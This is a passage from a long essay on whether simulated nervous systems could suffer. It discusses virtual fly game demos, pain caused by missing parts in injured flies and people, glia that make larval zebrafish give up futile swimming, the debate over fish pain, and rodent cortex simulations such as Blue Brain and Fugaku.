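Some people were alarmed, including a Reddit user who suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured. Mineault (2026) wrote *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* partly in response to such worries, and states in it that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". His reasons mostly concern how the demos work. Most of the demos whose code he could find lack a complete path from the senses through the connectome to movement. The developer of the fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said that it had overlearned a single song and made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, a flexible network trained on top of the connectome produces much of the behavior. Brunton and colleagues built a worm-driven fly to demonstrate this. Mineault also cites the biology that a connectome leaves out.

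This is a convincing case against treating the fly's skill at games as a sign of a mind, but a weaker case that the model feels nothing. People who are dreaming take in little through their senses and barely move, yet nightmares still frighten them. But a dreamer's brain is otherwise intact and has had years of experience with a body. The missing biology is stronger evidence against feeling than the missing loop, and the loop may yet be added. The machine in *Fly Rig Anatomy*, which was working by 12 September, already sends signals about its own motion back to the model's balance and leg-position neurons.

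The absence of learning is also only moderate evidence against suffering, because people with severe amnesia feel pain normally and then forget it. A model that can't learn presumably can't come to dread the next blow, but the present one could still hurt if the model can feel pain at all.

Some of the demos hardly run a brain model. According to the page for *FlyJack*, a blackjack game based on the older FlyWire map, each of the fly's decisions replays one of five precomputed simulations, and its gestures are scripted. Players can't tell this from watching the fly. In a replay, one neuron's spikes don't cause the next neuron's spikes, so even a functionalist should think that a thousand hands of blackjack add no experience beyond any that the original five simulations involved.

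Many copies of a live model can easily run at once. If 10,000 people each played a game with a live fly model for an hour a day, the copies would run for a total of 10,000 hours a day, which is more than a year. If the model had a one in a million chance of being able to feel, and it suffered the whole time it was running, the expected suffering would be 36 seconds a day, probably less than a vinegar trap causes in one kitchen. At a chance of one in a thousand, the expected suffering would be ten hours a day, so the number of players becomes a serious consideration as the models improve.

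The blogger Matt Webb doesn't think the model is being tormented either, but the lack of respect for it bothers him. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026), he writes that the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, and that stopping the experiments would be absurd when laboratories have bred and killed countless millions of real flies. But he thinks the wiring preserves something essential about the fly it came from, and that there's a small chance that future sentient software will descend from models like this one. He asks what people will do with a cat's connectome, or a baby's, if they get used to treating a fly's as a joke.

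Webb's worry is about habits, so it applies whether or not the present models can feel. But respect alone would not prevent accidents. A respectful programmer who didn't know what PPL101 does could connect it to the player's health bar as easily as a careless one. Wormuth evidently did know what the cells do, since he chose them because they carry a teaching signal, but nothing suggests that he thought of it as causing pain.

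Nobody reviews these projects before they go online. Requiring a review committee's approval would be excessive for the current models, and scientists rarely need it even to burn living flies. But a scientist who works on fly nociceptors usually knows which cells they are and what happens when they fire. A hobbyist can ask an AI model to write the whole program, as Jessica Paquette did for her Super Mario 64 fly, and may never learn which neurons the game stimulates.

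## Pain caused by missing parts: injured flies and people who lose sensation

Leaving parts out of a model could increase its capacity to suffer as well as reduce it. A virtual fly without legs can't burn its feet, and a virtual brain without a body has nothing to injure. But some parts of a nervous system keep pain in check, and an animal that loses them can become more sensitive to harm. Losing ordinary sensation can also cause pain. Biologists have traced one such change in flies, and people with comparable losses can report whether they feel pain.

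### A fly that loses a leg

In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) put fruit flies on a hot plate in groups of ten, raised the temperature in steps and counted how often the flies jumped. Uninjured flies rarely jumped at 38°C or below. At 42°C, which can kill a fly within minutes, each fly jumped about three times a minute. The team then cut off the right middle leg of week-old flies and tested them over the next three weeks.

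For the first two days, the injured flies behaved normally at 38°C. By the fifth day they were jumping at that temperature. The effect peaked on the seventh day and lasted past the twenty-first. At 42°C they jumped no more than uninjured flies, and they walked at normal speed, so the injury had lowered the temperature at which they tried to escape without making them generally restless. Doctors call pain from a normally harmless stimulus allodynia.

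The change was in the nerve cord, not the stump. The stump's nociceptors withered over the week, and stimulating it had no effect. When the researchers stimulated the uninjured leg on the other side, the escape signal reached the flight muscles 0.2 milliseconds sooner than in intact flies and lasted 0.2 milliseconds longer. The brain had lost no GABA, the fly's main inhibitory transmitter, but the part of the cord that serves the middle legs had lost about 40% because many of the neurons that make it had died.

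To test whether this loss caused the hypersensitivity, Khuong and colleagues made the inhibitory neurons produce p35, a protein that stops cells from self-destructing. The neurons then survived the amputation, and the flies did not become hypersensitive. The team also reduced certain GABA receptors on the nociceptors of uninjured flies, and these flies jumped at 38°C.

The receptor experiment most resembles a modelling error. It removed some inhibition and left everything else in place, much as a modeller does by omitting the inhibitory input to a nociceptor. The effects were milder than in the earlier worked example, where a relay neuron without its inhibition fired constantly. The flies reacted too strongly to warmth, but nothing suggests that they were in distress at room temperature.

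More reassuringly, amputation no longer destroyed the inhibitory neurons when the team blocked the nociceptors' output with tetanus toxin. The injured nociceptors seem to kill these neurons by overexciting them with acetylcholine. A virtual fly built without leg nociceptors is therefore more like the flies given the toxin than those that only lost a leg. Neurons can't die in Shiu and colleagues' model, so removing a virtual leg would leave all the inhibition in place.

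Prokhorenko and Smyth (2026), in *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*, repeated the amputation in another laboratory and found the same hypersensitivity after a week and the same loss of GABA. They also found that calcium activity in the nerve cord's astrocytes, a type of glia, rose sharply on the fourth day after the injury. When they suppressed the genes that let calcium into these cells, the flies did not become hypersensitive. Forcing the calcium channels open made uninjured flies jump at 38°C. A model without glia therefore couldn't develop this condition the way a fly does, though its builders could still create the hypersensitivity by leaving out inhibition.

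None of this shows that the injured flies were in pain. A fly with five legs may be slower to get away, so it makes sense for it to jump earlier. Khuong and colleagues suggest that this change helps injured animals survive, which it could do even if the flies felt nothing.

### People who hurt where they have no sensation

After a complete spinal cord injury, a person may feel constant burning in a foot that can't feel a pinprick. In *Vitamin D deficiency and neuropathic pain in chronic spinal cord injury*, 96 of 182 people with spinal cord injuries had neuropathic pain, meaning pain caused by damage to the nervous system. In 36 of those 96, the pain was well below the level of the injury.

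*Acute injury characteristics predict chronic neuropathic pain development after spinal cord injury* (Fond, Arellano and colleagues, 2026) found neuropathic pain in 36 of 61 patients (59%) six to twelve months after the injury. It cites a pooled estimate of 57% from 24 studies with 6,318 participants, and a 2012 study in which 17% of patients with this pain rated their quality of life as "worse than death".

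Phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb they no longer have, is about as common, but estimates depend heavily on who asks and when. *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, a telephone survey in South Africa, found it in 72% of people with amputations, and the same team's earlier review of published studies gave a pooled figure of 64%. *Pain After Lower Limb Amputations* reports it in 58% of 360 people on a registry in Heidelberg. *Incidence of Clinically Documented Phantom Limb Pain During Hospitalization* reports that doctors at a Japanese hospital recorded it for only 10% of 298 patients, but those records covered only the first month or two after surgery, and some patients may not have mentioned the pain.

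A stroke can cause similar pain if it damages the pathways that carry sensation. About 11% of stroke survivors develop central post-stroke pain, though estimates vary widely. The risk is much higher when the stroke hits the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. *Somatosensory Profile of Central Post Stroke Pain of Thalamic Origin* cites estimates of 25% to 33% for thalamic strokes. Pooling three small studies with 93 patients in total gives 52%. *Dissecting central post-stroke pain* compared 39 patients who had this pain with stroke patients who had either other kinds of pain or none. Of the 39, 82% described burning, and the group had lost more sensation than the other stroke patients.

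These reports establish that losing sensation can lead to felt pain, at least in people. They also show that an observer might notice little of this pain. Someone with pain in a missing hand has no hand to pull away, and without language they would struggle to show where it hurt.

### Four explanations

Nobody has established why this pain occurs. The main explanations don't exclude one another, but they predict different things for a brain model.

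One is disinhibition, as in the flies. *Alteration of White Matter in Patients with Central Post-Stroke Pain* describes a version for strokes, in which damage to the outer part of the thalamus releases a pain pathway closer to the middle of the brain. Khuong and colleagues cite evidence from mice that removing inhibitory neurons from the spinal cord is enough to cause allodynia, and that transplanting new ones into mice with neuropathic pain can reverse it.

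The thalamus might also generate the pain itself. Its neurons have calcium channels that can open only after the cell's voltage has been unusually low for a while. When a neuron loses its normal excitatory input, its voltage falls, and the next small excitatory input can set off a rapid burst of spikes instead of a single spike. On this view, the rest of the brain responds to the bursts as it would to a signal of injury.

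A third explanation is that the pain still depends on signals from the body. A cut nerve can form a tangle of endings in the stump that fires without any stimulus, and the brain attributes the signals to the missing limb. After a stroke, the nerves in the limb are healthy, but the damaged brain may turn their ordinary signals into pain. To test this, doctors injected the anaesthetic lidocaine around the nerves of a painful limb in eight people with central post-stroke pain. Within half an hour, the pain was gone in seven of them and had fallen by more than half in the other. The nerve block may not account for all of this relief, because the patients knew what they were getting, and lidocaine that enters the blood can relieve neuropathic pain without blocking a nerve.

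An experiment on mice seems to contradict it. *Functional characterization of a mouse model for central post-stroke pain* describes mice that became hypersensitive after researchers damaged the part of the thalamus where strokes typically cause this pain. Drugs that act on key parts of the pain system in the body and spinal cord didn't affect the hypersensitivity, but lidocaine injected into the damaged thalamus did, which suggests that the fault lies in the thalamus. However, the drugs targeted only particular parts of the pain system, while a nerve block can stop nearly every signal from a limb, including touch. The researchers also measured the mice's reactions to stimuli, which can't occur without some input. Perhaps the pain needs both a damaged thalamus and incoming signals that it processes incorrectly.

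The last explanation is that the pain comes from a mismatch between expected and actual signals. The brain sends a command to move the missing hand and expects to feel it move, but no signal returns, and the discrepancy somehow registers as pain. This fits the strange sensations many patients have of their own bodies, which *Altered bodily perceptions in chronic neuropathic pain conditions and implications for treatment* reviews alongside treatments that use virtual reality. But a mismatch can't be enough by itself, because a dentist's injection also removes signals the brain expects, and the lip feels swollen but doesn't hurt.

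### A brain model without a body

Researchers who run a brain model without a body have to decide what its sensory neurons should do. They can leave these neurons silent or feed them random spikes to keep the network active. They may also leave out the pathways that damp pain, either because these lie outside the part of the brain being modelled or depend on chemicals that the model lacks. The four explanations lead to different predictions about these choices.

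| Explanation | Silent inputs | Random inputs | No damping pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinhibition | Trouble if the missing signals normally drive inhibition and something else excites the pain circuit | Trouble if the noise excites the pain circuit more than the cells that restrain it | Trouble |
| Abnormal thalamic firing | Trouble if the model neurons can fire in bursts | Less likely, because the thalamus still receives input | No clear prediction |
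| Signals from the body | No trouble | Trouble if the noise activates nociceptors, or if the model misinterprets touch | Any such signals could hurt more |
| Mismatch | Trouble if the model predicts the results of its own movements | Trouble on the same condition | No clear prediction |

Nociceptors are normally silent when nothing is wrong, but many of the neurons that detect touch and posture fire all the time, even in a resting animal. In mammals, signals from touch neurons help to inhibit pain in the spinal cord, which is why rubbing a bumped elbow helps. A model with silent inputs would lose this inhibition. The loss would make no difference in Shiu and colleagues' fly model, which is silent at rest, but it could release a pain signal in a model with resting activity.

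If the nerve block result is right, though, giving a model no input from a body may be fairly safe, even if its thalamus is damaged. Such a model is in much the same position as the stroke patients after their injections, most of whom were free of pain.

Bursting in the thalamus is a danger only in models detailed enough to produce it. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has no calcium channels, so it just fires less when it loses input. Neurons with realistic ion channels could burst. Adding biological detail may therefore not make emulations steadily safer.

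Random input to nociceptors can resemble an injury signal. Suppose a modeller gave every sensory neuron in the male fly's brain and nerve cord ten random spikes a second. The roughly 30 nociceptors in the abdomen would together fire about 300 times a second, and the network would receive something like the signal for a burn across the whole abdomen. In a resting fly these cells are probably almost silent, since room temperature doesn't activate them. It would be better to leave them silent and give the touch and posture neurons their normal resting activity, but a modeller can do this only if someone has worked out which cells are which.

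The effect of leaving out the damping pathways is harder to predict. In mammals, the brainstem sends the spinal cord some signals that can reduce pain and others that amplify it, so a model that lacks both might be more sensitive or less. The effect also depends on when the damping normally operates. If it is always on, removing it would raise the level of pain from the start, but if it switches on only in emergencies, a model without it would start out normal and then have no way to relieve pain when an emergency came. Even less is known about insects. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* notes that injury makes insects more sensitive, but that nobody knows how signals from the brain affect this sensitivity.

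The mismatch explanation applies only to models that compare predicted sensory input with the input they receive. It might have applied to CyberChild if someone had disconnected its body, because CyberChild sent copies of its muscle commands back to its sensory regions. A model that only relays signals from one neuron to the next makes no such predictions, unless the copied wiring happens to contain circuits that do. In that case, a simple virtual body could help prevent a mismatch, even if the researchers have no interest in behaviour.

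### Why most missing parts might not hurt

The damage isn't enough by itself to cause pain, since many people with the same kind of damage have none. In the Heidelberg registry, 42% of those who answered had no phantom limb pain, and even by the highest estimate, nearly half of patients with thalamic strokes don't develop central pain. Researchers suspect that genes make some people more susceptible, but they haven't studied this systematically.

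Some of the known risk factors involve injury or earlier pain. In the South African survey, people were more likely to have phantom limb pain if they had been in pain before the operation or had pain in the stump. In a study of only 61 patients, Fond and colleagues found that the number and severity of a patient's other injuries helped to predict neuropathic pain after a spinal cord injury. A programmer who leaves out a limb doesn't crush any nerves or inflame any tissue. If injury usually starts the pain, leaving a part out of a model is less likely to cause pain than the loss of that part in an animal.

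People born without a limb provide further evidence for this. According to *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees*, 48.5% of people who lost a limb after the age of six have phantom limb pain, compared with 15% to 20.5% of those who lost one earlier. People born without the limb have this pain least often. At least 20% of them feel a phantom limb, according to *Altered bodily perceptions*, but phantom limbs can be painless.

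Which of these groups a disembodied model resembles depends on how its builders made it. CyberChild without a body would be like a person born without a limb, because its circuits never belonged to an animal that had a body. An emulation based on a scan of an adult fly is more like an adult with an amputation, because the fly's nervous system developed in a body with six legs and the copied wiring still has places for the legs' signals to arrive. The low rate of pain in people born without a limb is therefore less reassuring for emulations than for models designed from scratch.

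But a scanned model also differs from an adult who has lost a limb, because the synapses in most current models never change. Much of the pain in people seems to take time to develop. In the vitamin D study, 88.5% of those with neuropathic pain said it began more than three months after their spinal cord injury. The injured flies took about five days to become hypersensitive. If slow reorganisation of the nervous system causes the pain, a model with fixed synapses can't develop it, however long it runs.

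Some of the evidence on timing doesn't fit this. Fond and colleagues found that 75% of patients who had any pain three months after a spinal cord injury already had neuropathic pain. *Altered bodily perceptions* cites a rate of 72% for phantom limb pain eight days after amputation, and about a quarter of people with central post-stroke pain have had it since the stroke itself. Some reorganisation could happen in eight days, but hardly any could happen before pain that starts with the stroke. Cases where the pain begins at once are probably the best guide to what a model with fixed synapses could do.

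Most random faults in a brain model, as opposed to missing limbs, probably wouldn't cause pain. Weakening inhibition throughout the model would likely cause something like a whole-brain seizure, which usually makes people unconscious. Too much inhibition would stop its neurons from firing. Pain seems to require more selective damage. For example, strokes in the thalamus, a small part of the brain, are several times as likely to cause central pain as strokes in general.

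However, modellers discard faulty models that are silent or seizing, because those are obviously useless. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that of 1,000 faulty versions of a model, 900 are silent or seizing, 98 run more or less normally, and 2 run normally except for a disinhibited pain pathway. Discarding the 900 raises the share of versions with a disinhibited pain pathway from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50.

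Most modellers leave out the body, the glia and the neuromodulators because these are the hardest parts to measure or simulate, so different laboratories' models are likely to lack the same parts. If one of these omissions caused distress, comparing a model with other groups' models wouldn't reveal it, because they would all have the same fault.

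## The larval zebrafish and the glia that make it give up

The larval zebrafish is the leading candidate for the first emulation of an animal with a backbone. In its first week it is about half a centimetre long and has around 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fruit fly. It is also transparent, so researchers can watch most of its brain through a microscope while it behaves.

When a larval zebrafish swims without moving forward, it struggles for a while and then stops. Glia make it stop, and almost all brain models leave glia out. A model of this fish built only from neurons might therefore keep struggling where a real fish would give up.

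### One fish, recorded and then mapped

A zebrafish larva takes in oxygen through its skin until it is about 15 days old, so researchers can hold its head in a gel for hours without anaesthetic. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, a dataset of activity from over 70,000 neurons in one larva, recorded for about two hours across nine behavioural tasks. The microscope scanned the brain about once a second. A newer method measures voltage more than 200 times a second in a quarter to a third of the brain, but its published data come from a single fish.

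Researchers at Janelia, Harvard and Google recorded a six-day-old larva and then mapped the same animal's wiring. According to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, the map contains about 140,000 neurons and proofreading it requires about 35 person-years. Januszewski and Jain reported in September 2026 that a preliminary version was available and the fully proofread map was still to come. Outside laboratories can apply for early access if they agree not to submit papers on the data before December 2027.

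*Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (Chen, 2026) lists the tasks this fish performed, including one in which swimming had no effect. Modellers will therefore have the fish's wiring and a recording of its neurons as it gave up. The electron microscope images also show the shapes of its glia, but the activity data are for neurons and won't show what the glia were doing at the time.

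Harvard and Google have released a second map, of a seven-day-old larva, with 187,053 cell bodies in the brain, spinal cord and nearby ganglia. Genetic markers identify 26,915 of these cells as releasing glutamate, which mostly excites other neurons in vertebrates, and 14,510 as releasing the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Modellers therefore have direct evidence of whether about 22% of the cells excite or inhibit others, while the fly modellers had to rely on a program's predictions.

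Existing zebrafish models are much more limited than these data. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) modelled about 3,000 brainstem neurons that help hold the eyes still. Liu and colleagues (2024) built simZFish, which has a seven-segment body and two cameras for eyes. Its controller represents groups of neurons by their average firing rates, and a robot version can hold its place in moving water by sight. Other researchers have trained networks to predict later activity in the ZAPBench recording from earlier activity, but predictions far ahead remain poor, and training on two other fish didn't help.

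### Swimming that gets nowhere

When their surroundings appear to move, larval zebrafish swim in the same direction, which keeps them from drifting away in a stream. Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) used this behaviour in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*. They paralysed larvae, projected moving stripes beneath them and recorded the nerve signals that would have moved their tails. At first, each attempt to swim made the stripes slide backwards, as if the fish had moved forwards. Then the researchers stopped the swimming signals from affecting the stripes, which kept moving whatever the fish did.

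The fish swam harder, then stopped after tens of seconds. They stayed passive for about as long and then tried again. The researchers call this futility-induced passivity.

The failed attempts activated a group of hindbrain neurons that release noradrenaline, a neuromodulator involved in arousal. With each failure, calcium rose in nearby radial astrocytes, a type of glia with long fibres. Once enough calcium had built up, the glia activated inhibitory neurons that suppressed swimming.

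Mu and colleagues then tested whether these cells cause the fish to give up. Fish gave up less when the team destroyed the noradrenaline neurons or the glia, and activating the glia directly made fish stop even though their swimming was working. So the glia count failures, and that count makes the fish give up.

Such a count can work like the voltage of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, but over seconds instead of milliseconds. Suppose each failed attempt adds one unit of calcium, which then drains away with a time constant of τ seconds. If the fish fails r times a second, the calcium level c follows

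dc/dt = r − c/τ

and approaches rτ. The fish gives up if c reaches a threshold on the way, and the earlier formula for the time a neuron takes to spike gives the delay, with rτ in place of I. The numbers below are invented, with a threshold of 12 units.

| Time constant | Failed attempts | Level approached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | one a second | 20 | gives up after 18 seconds |
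| 20 seconds | one every 4 seconds | 5 | keeps swimming |
| 10 seconds | one a second | 10 | never gives up |
| 60 seconds | one every 4 seconds | 15 | gives up after 97 seconds |

If glial calcium decays with a time constant of 20 seconds, the fish tolerates occasional failure but stops when nothing works. At 10 seconds the calcium decays too fast, and the fish struggles for as long as it would without glia. At 60 seconds it gives up even if most of its strokes succeed. So even if a model includes glia, one wrong constant can undo the benefit.

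### How the struggle starts and stops

Noradrenaline also causes the burst of effort that comes before the fish gives up. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, separated the two effects with drugs. Propranolol, which blocks one type of noradrenaline receptor, weakened the burst. Fish given prazosin, which blocks the type through which noradrenaline acts on the glia, struggled as hard as usual but gave up less.

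They also found that the glia signal to neurons by releasing ATP, which also carries energy inside cells. Enzymes outside the cells convert the ATP into adenosine, which activates the inhibitory neurons. Caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, and fish given caffeine spent less time passive, though they struggled about as often.

Prazosin and caffeine act on many cells, so these results alone don't prove that glia are responsible. But the researchers also engineered fish whose glia pump out calcium, and these fish stayed passive for less time. When the researchers silenced the neurons and activated the glia directly, ATP still rose.

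The response also occurs without virtual stripes. Ultraviolet light is unpleasant for larvae, and freely swimming fish that couldn't escape it swam hard and then went still. Fish in which the light also released extra ATP started to struggle at the same time as the others but gave up sooner.

### A model that cannot give up

The noradrenaline neurons also release glutamate, which quickly excites other neurons through ordinary synapses. A model built from the wiring diagram would include those synapses but not the route through the glia, which depends on chemicals released into the space between cells. So a neuron-only model could include some of the mechanism that starts the struggle but not what ends it.

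A modeller could put such a model into a hopeless situation without noticing. Suppose someone wants to see how a disembodied zebrafish brain responds to motion and plays it a film of drifting stripes. The film doesn't respond when the model tries to swim, so every attempt fails, as in Mu and colleagues' experiment. The model might face this for a whole weekend, whereas a real fish in a laboratory faces it for a couple of minutes at a time.

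It might not struggle, though. The noradrenaline neurons respond to a mismatch between what the fish does and what it sees, and a model with badly set parameters might never detect the mismatch. The fish may also be able to give up without this circuit. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes larvae of 10 to 15 days that become immobile after shocks they can't escape. The ventral habenula was unusually active as they did so. This area is made of neurons and lies well away from the hindbrain glia, so a neuron-only model might be able to give up this way too. But both new maps are of younger fish, and it isn't clear that failed swimming would activate the habenula in the same way.

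Modellers can also reproduce the giving up without reproducing its cause. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) describes a virtual zebrafish that learns by reinforcement from a reward generated inside the agent, and that switches between swimming and passivity much as larvae do. Such a model is useful for studying why an animal might give up, but in an emulation, a rule that only stopped the tail could hide a brain that was still in the state that drives struggling.

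### Whether struggling is worse than giving up

If the fish feels anything, either struggling or giving up could be the worse phase. Scientists often compare this kind of giving up to depression, which would make passivity the greater concern, but struggling looks more like panic.

Duque, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for the first view in *Ketamine induces plasticity in a norepinephrine-astroglial circuit to promote behavioral perseverance*. They briefly exposed larvae to ketamine, an anaesthetic that relieves depression in some people at lower doses. After the drug had washed out, the fish swam normally when swimming worked and spent less time passive when it didn't. The effect lasted at least a day. Two days of exposure to a stress hormone made larvae more passive when swimming didn't work, and ketamine reversed this.

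Ketamine seems to work by overstimulating the circuit. During the exposure, calcium in the glia stayed high for more than 20 minutes, and afterwards both the noradrenaline neurons and the glia responded less to failure. Stimulating either cell type directly for half an hour, without ketamine, also made fish persevere more afterwards. Mice may have a similar mechanism. When the team hung mice by the tail, calcium in the astrocytes of one area of cortex rose as the mice struggled and peaked as they went limp.

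This tells us what makes a fish quick to give up, but it is weaker evidence about how giving up feels. A depressed person may abandon a hopeless task sooner than other people, but it doesn't follow that stopping feels worse than carrying on. Duque and colleagues note that scientists generally don't regard the equivalent tests in mice as models of depression.

There are also reasons to think the struggle is worse than the passivity. Struggling uses energy, and stopping lets the fish recover before it tries again. Adenosine, the chemical that ends the struggle, also makes mammals sleepy, so passivity may be more like rest than despair. The noradrenaline neurons also respond to other emergencies. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* found that stimulating them for a minute changes a larva's swimming and breathing much as a shortage of oxygen does. A model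 with these neurons stuck on might therefore be in a state closer to suffocation than to a tiring swim.

Endless struggle seems the more worrying fault, mainly because the real fish has a mechanism for ending it. This judgement rests on fairly thin evidence, and experiments on living fish could improve it. The obvious experiment is to activate the glia whenever a fish enters one half of a dish and see whether it stays away, but a fish stops swimming when its glia are active, so it would remain in that half whether it liked it or not.

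It would be better to let the fish struggle over one floor pattern and lie passive over another, then later offer it a choice between the patterns without stimulating it. Larvae can learn to avoid places where they have been shocked, so this may be feasible. If the fish avoided the pattern linked to struggling, that would suggest struggling is worse for it than passivity. It wouldn't prove that either state is felt, for the same reason that a fly's learned avoidance doesn't. Researchers could also compare whole-brain activity in each phase with activity during an injury.

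### The dispute over fish pain

All this assumes that fish can feel, which the neuroscientist Brian Key disputes. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2014), he argues that feeling requires nervous tissue with certain properties, and that mammals and birds have this tissue but fish don't. He regards fish's reactions to injury as reflexes.

In a later article in *Animal Sentience*, Key starts from the principle that structure determines function. For example, all vertebrates that smell use similar structures in the olfactory bulb. He argues that pain in people depends on the cortex, with its layers of neurons and dense connections within and between regions. Since fish have nothing organised like this, he finds it implausible that they feel pain.

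The case for fish pain rests largely on behaviour. In 2003, Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle reported that rainbow trout have nociceptors on the face. They also injected bee venom or acetic acid into the lips of some trout. These fish rocked from side to side and took about twice as long to start feeding again as fish injected with salt water. Those given acid also rubbed their lips on the gravel. Morphine reduced the rocking and rubbing. In a related experiment, trout given acid did not avoid an unfamiliar object, as if distracted.

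Critics such as the neuroscientist James Rose doubted these results. Another team injected trout with acid and saw no rocking or rubbing, but Sneddon replied that they had used much stronger acid. Even if the behaviour is real, a reflex could make a fish rub a sore lip. Sneddon's later work on zebrafish is harder to explain as a reflex. Zebrafish normally prefer a tank with plants and gravel to a bare one, but after an injection of acid they moved to the bare tank if its water contained a painkiller. A fish that gives up something it likes for relief seems to be doing more than reacting to a stimulus, although a system without feelings could in principle do the same.

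*Ethics and Care* adds the biologist Donald Broom's argument that the opioid systems that regulate pain are very widespread among animals. Insects and snails have them too, so either pain is extremely common or an opioid system can exist without it. The argument is therefore weaker evidence that fish feel pain than it seems.

Critics usually reply to Key that brains can do the same job with different parts. Fish, for example, see without a visual cortex. Key can answer that anatomists know which part of the fish brain handles vision, while nobody has identified a part that produces felt pain. A bigger problem for him is that he counts birds among the animals that feel pain. Birds lack a mammal's six-layered neocortex, so he has to say which features of the cortex matter, and fish might have those features in another form.

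The new maps may test this. *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra-Regions*, a conference abstract from Harvard, reports loops between the larva's pallium (the upper part of its forebrain) and a relay area deeper in the brain. It suggests they might correspond to the loops between thalamus and cortex in mammals. If the finding is confirmed, Key's argument can't rest on fish lacking such connections, though the loops alone wouldn't show that the fish feels pain.

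Scientists still disagree about whether fish are sentient. *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* quotes an expert panel of the European Food Safety Authority, which found evidence that some fish have brain structures "potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear". *Individuality really matters for fish welfare* treats fish as sentient. *Fish welfare in a changing world* acknowledges that its own authors' views range from strong scepticism to full acceptance.

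Key's argument requires great confidence about what any brain must have in order to feel, but the human evidence supports only a claim about human brains. Researchers even dispute whether mammals need a cortex to feel. So it seems more likely than not that adult fish can feel pain. The case for a week-old larva is weaker, because it has about a hundredth of an adult's neurons and most of the behavioural evidence comes from older fish.

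### Opposite advice for an engineer

Suppose a laboratory has most of a zebrafish model running but hasn't finished tracing the forebrain. If Key is right about fish and the same reasoning applies to software, the model's nociceptors, hindbrain and missing glia have no moral importance, and its struggling harms no one. But a modeller might fill the gap in the forebrain with a large trained network, with many layers and strong connections between distant parts, because that is a convenient way to get the rest of the model working properly. On Key's account, pain requires features of this sort, which fish lack, so the shortcut could make a harmless model risky.

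An engineer who found Sneddon's evidence convincing would instead treat the fish's own circuits as the main risk. The priority would be to keep the nociceptors from firing and to add the glia and the opioid system early. The trained network would matter mostly for its effect on the fish's circuits.

Some precautions are easy enough to take without choosing a side. The laboratory can make the model's swimming change what it sees, so that its efforts have an effect. It can also represent the glia with a slow variable like the one in the equation above, which takes very little computing power.

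The forebrain is a harder case. Key's view is a reason to leave the gap empty until the real wiring is available. But the forebrain may help restrain the circuits below it, and if fish can feel without a complete one, leaving the gap empty could itself cause distress.

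## Simulated mouse cortex and the dispute over where feeling arises

Few people doubt that mice feel pain, so an accurate copy of a mouse brain would be a stronger candidate for suffering than a copy of a fly or fish brain. Nobody is close to making such a copy. Modellers have simulated pieces of rodent cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and in 2025 a whole mouse cortex. These models have no brainstem, thalamus or body.

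Neuroscientists disagree about whether a cortex could feel anything on its own. Most theories place consciousness in the cortex, but a minority of researchers think basic feelings arise in the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. If they are right, these simulations of mouse cortex leave out the part of the brain where suffering would arise.

### A grain of rat cortex

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland set out to rebuild rodent cortex in software. *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and other sensations from the body. The modelled piece is about the size of a coarse grain of sand and has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

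Each simulated neuron is a branching tree of electrical compartments with its own ion channels, far more detailed than the identical units in Shiu and colleagues' fly model. The team had no wiring map of this tissue, so they generated one by placing digital neurons in the volume, letting synapses form where branches came close together, and limiting the number of synapses to match counts from real tissue. The model reproduced the results of a range of experiments on brain slices and living animals without further tuning.

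The simulated wiring doesn't match that of any real rat. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's criticism that the method aims for a brain that is realistically connected only "in the statistical sense". Neurons' branches that come close to each other don't always connect, and the real rules for which ones do may be more complicated.

*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes the project's later model, which is about 140 times larger, with 4.2 million neurons. A piece of cortex normally receives a lot of excitation from the rest of the brain. The team replaced this with random input to each neuron and adjusted the input until the activity resembled a living animal's. They could make the model's activity resemble that of an awake or an anaesthetised rat.

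### A whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle reported a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that the simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. The team took the cell properties and the connections between regions from two Allen Institute databases.

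Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that each simulated neuron has hundreds of compartments. But according to the website of Neulite, the program that simulated them, the neurons are "perisomatic". In such models, the active ion channels are around the cell body, and the branches only pass signals along. A real neuron's branches also have active channels, which influence what the cell responds to.

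The full simulation took up to 32 seconds to compute one second of brain activity. This is fast for such a detailed model, but a weekend on one of the world's most powerful computers would still simulate less than two hours of brain activity. If the model could suffer, the computing time it needs would limit how long the suffering lasted, at least until computers improve.

The scientific results so far are modest. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state, and ScienceAlert's *Supercomputer creates one of the most realistic virtual brains ever seen* mentions findings about how brain waves synchronise and how the two hemispheres interact. The simulated connections can't change with experience. Arkhipov also listed neuromodulators and detailed sensory input among the missing parts, and warned that a simulation can run successfully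 and still be incomplete or inaccurate.

### How far away a whole mouse is

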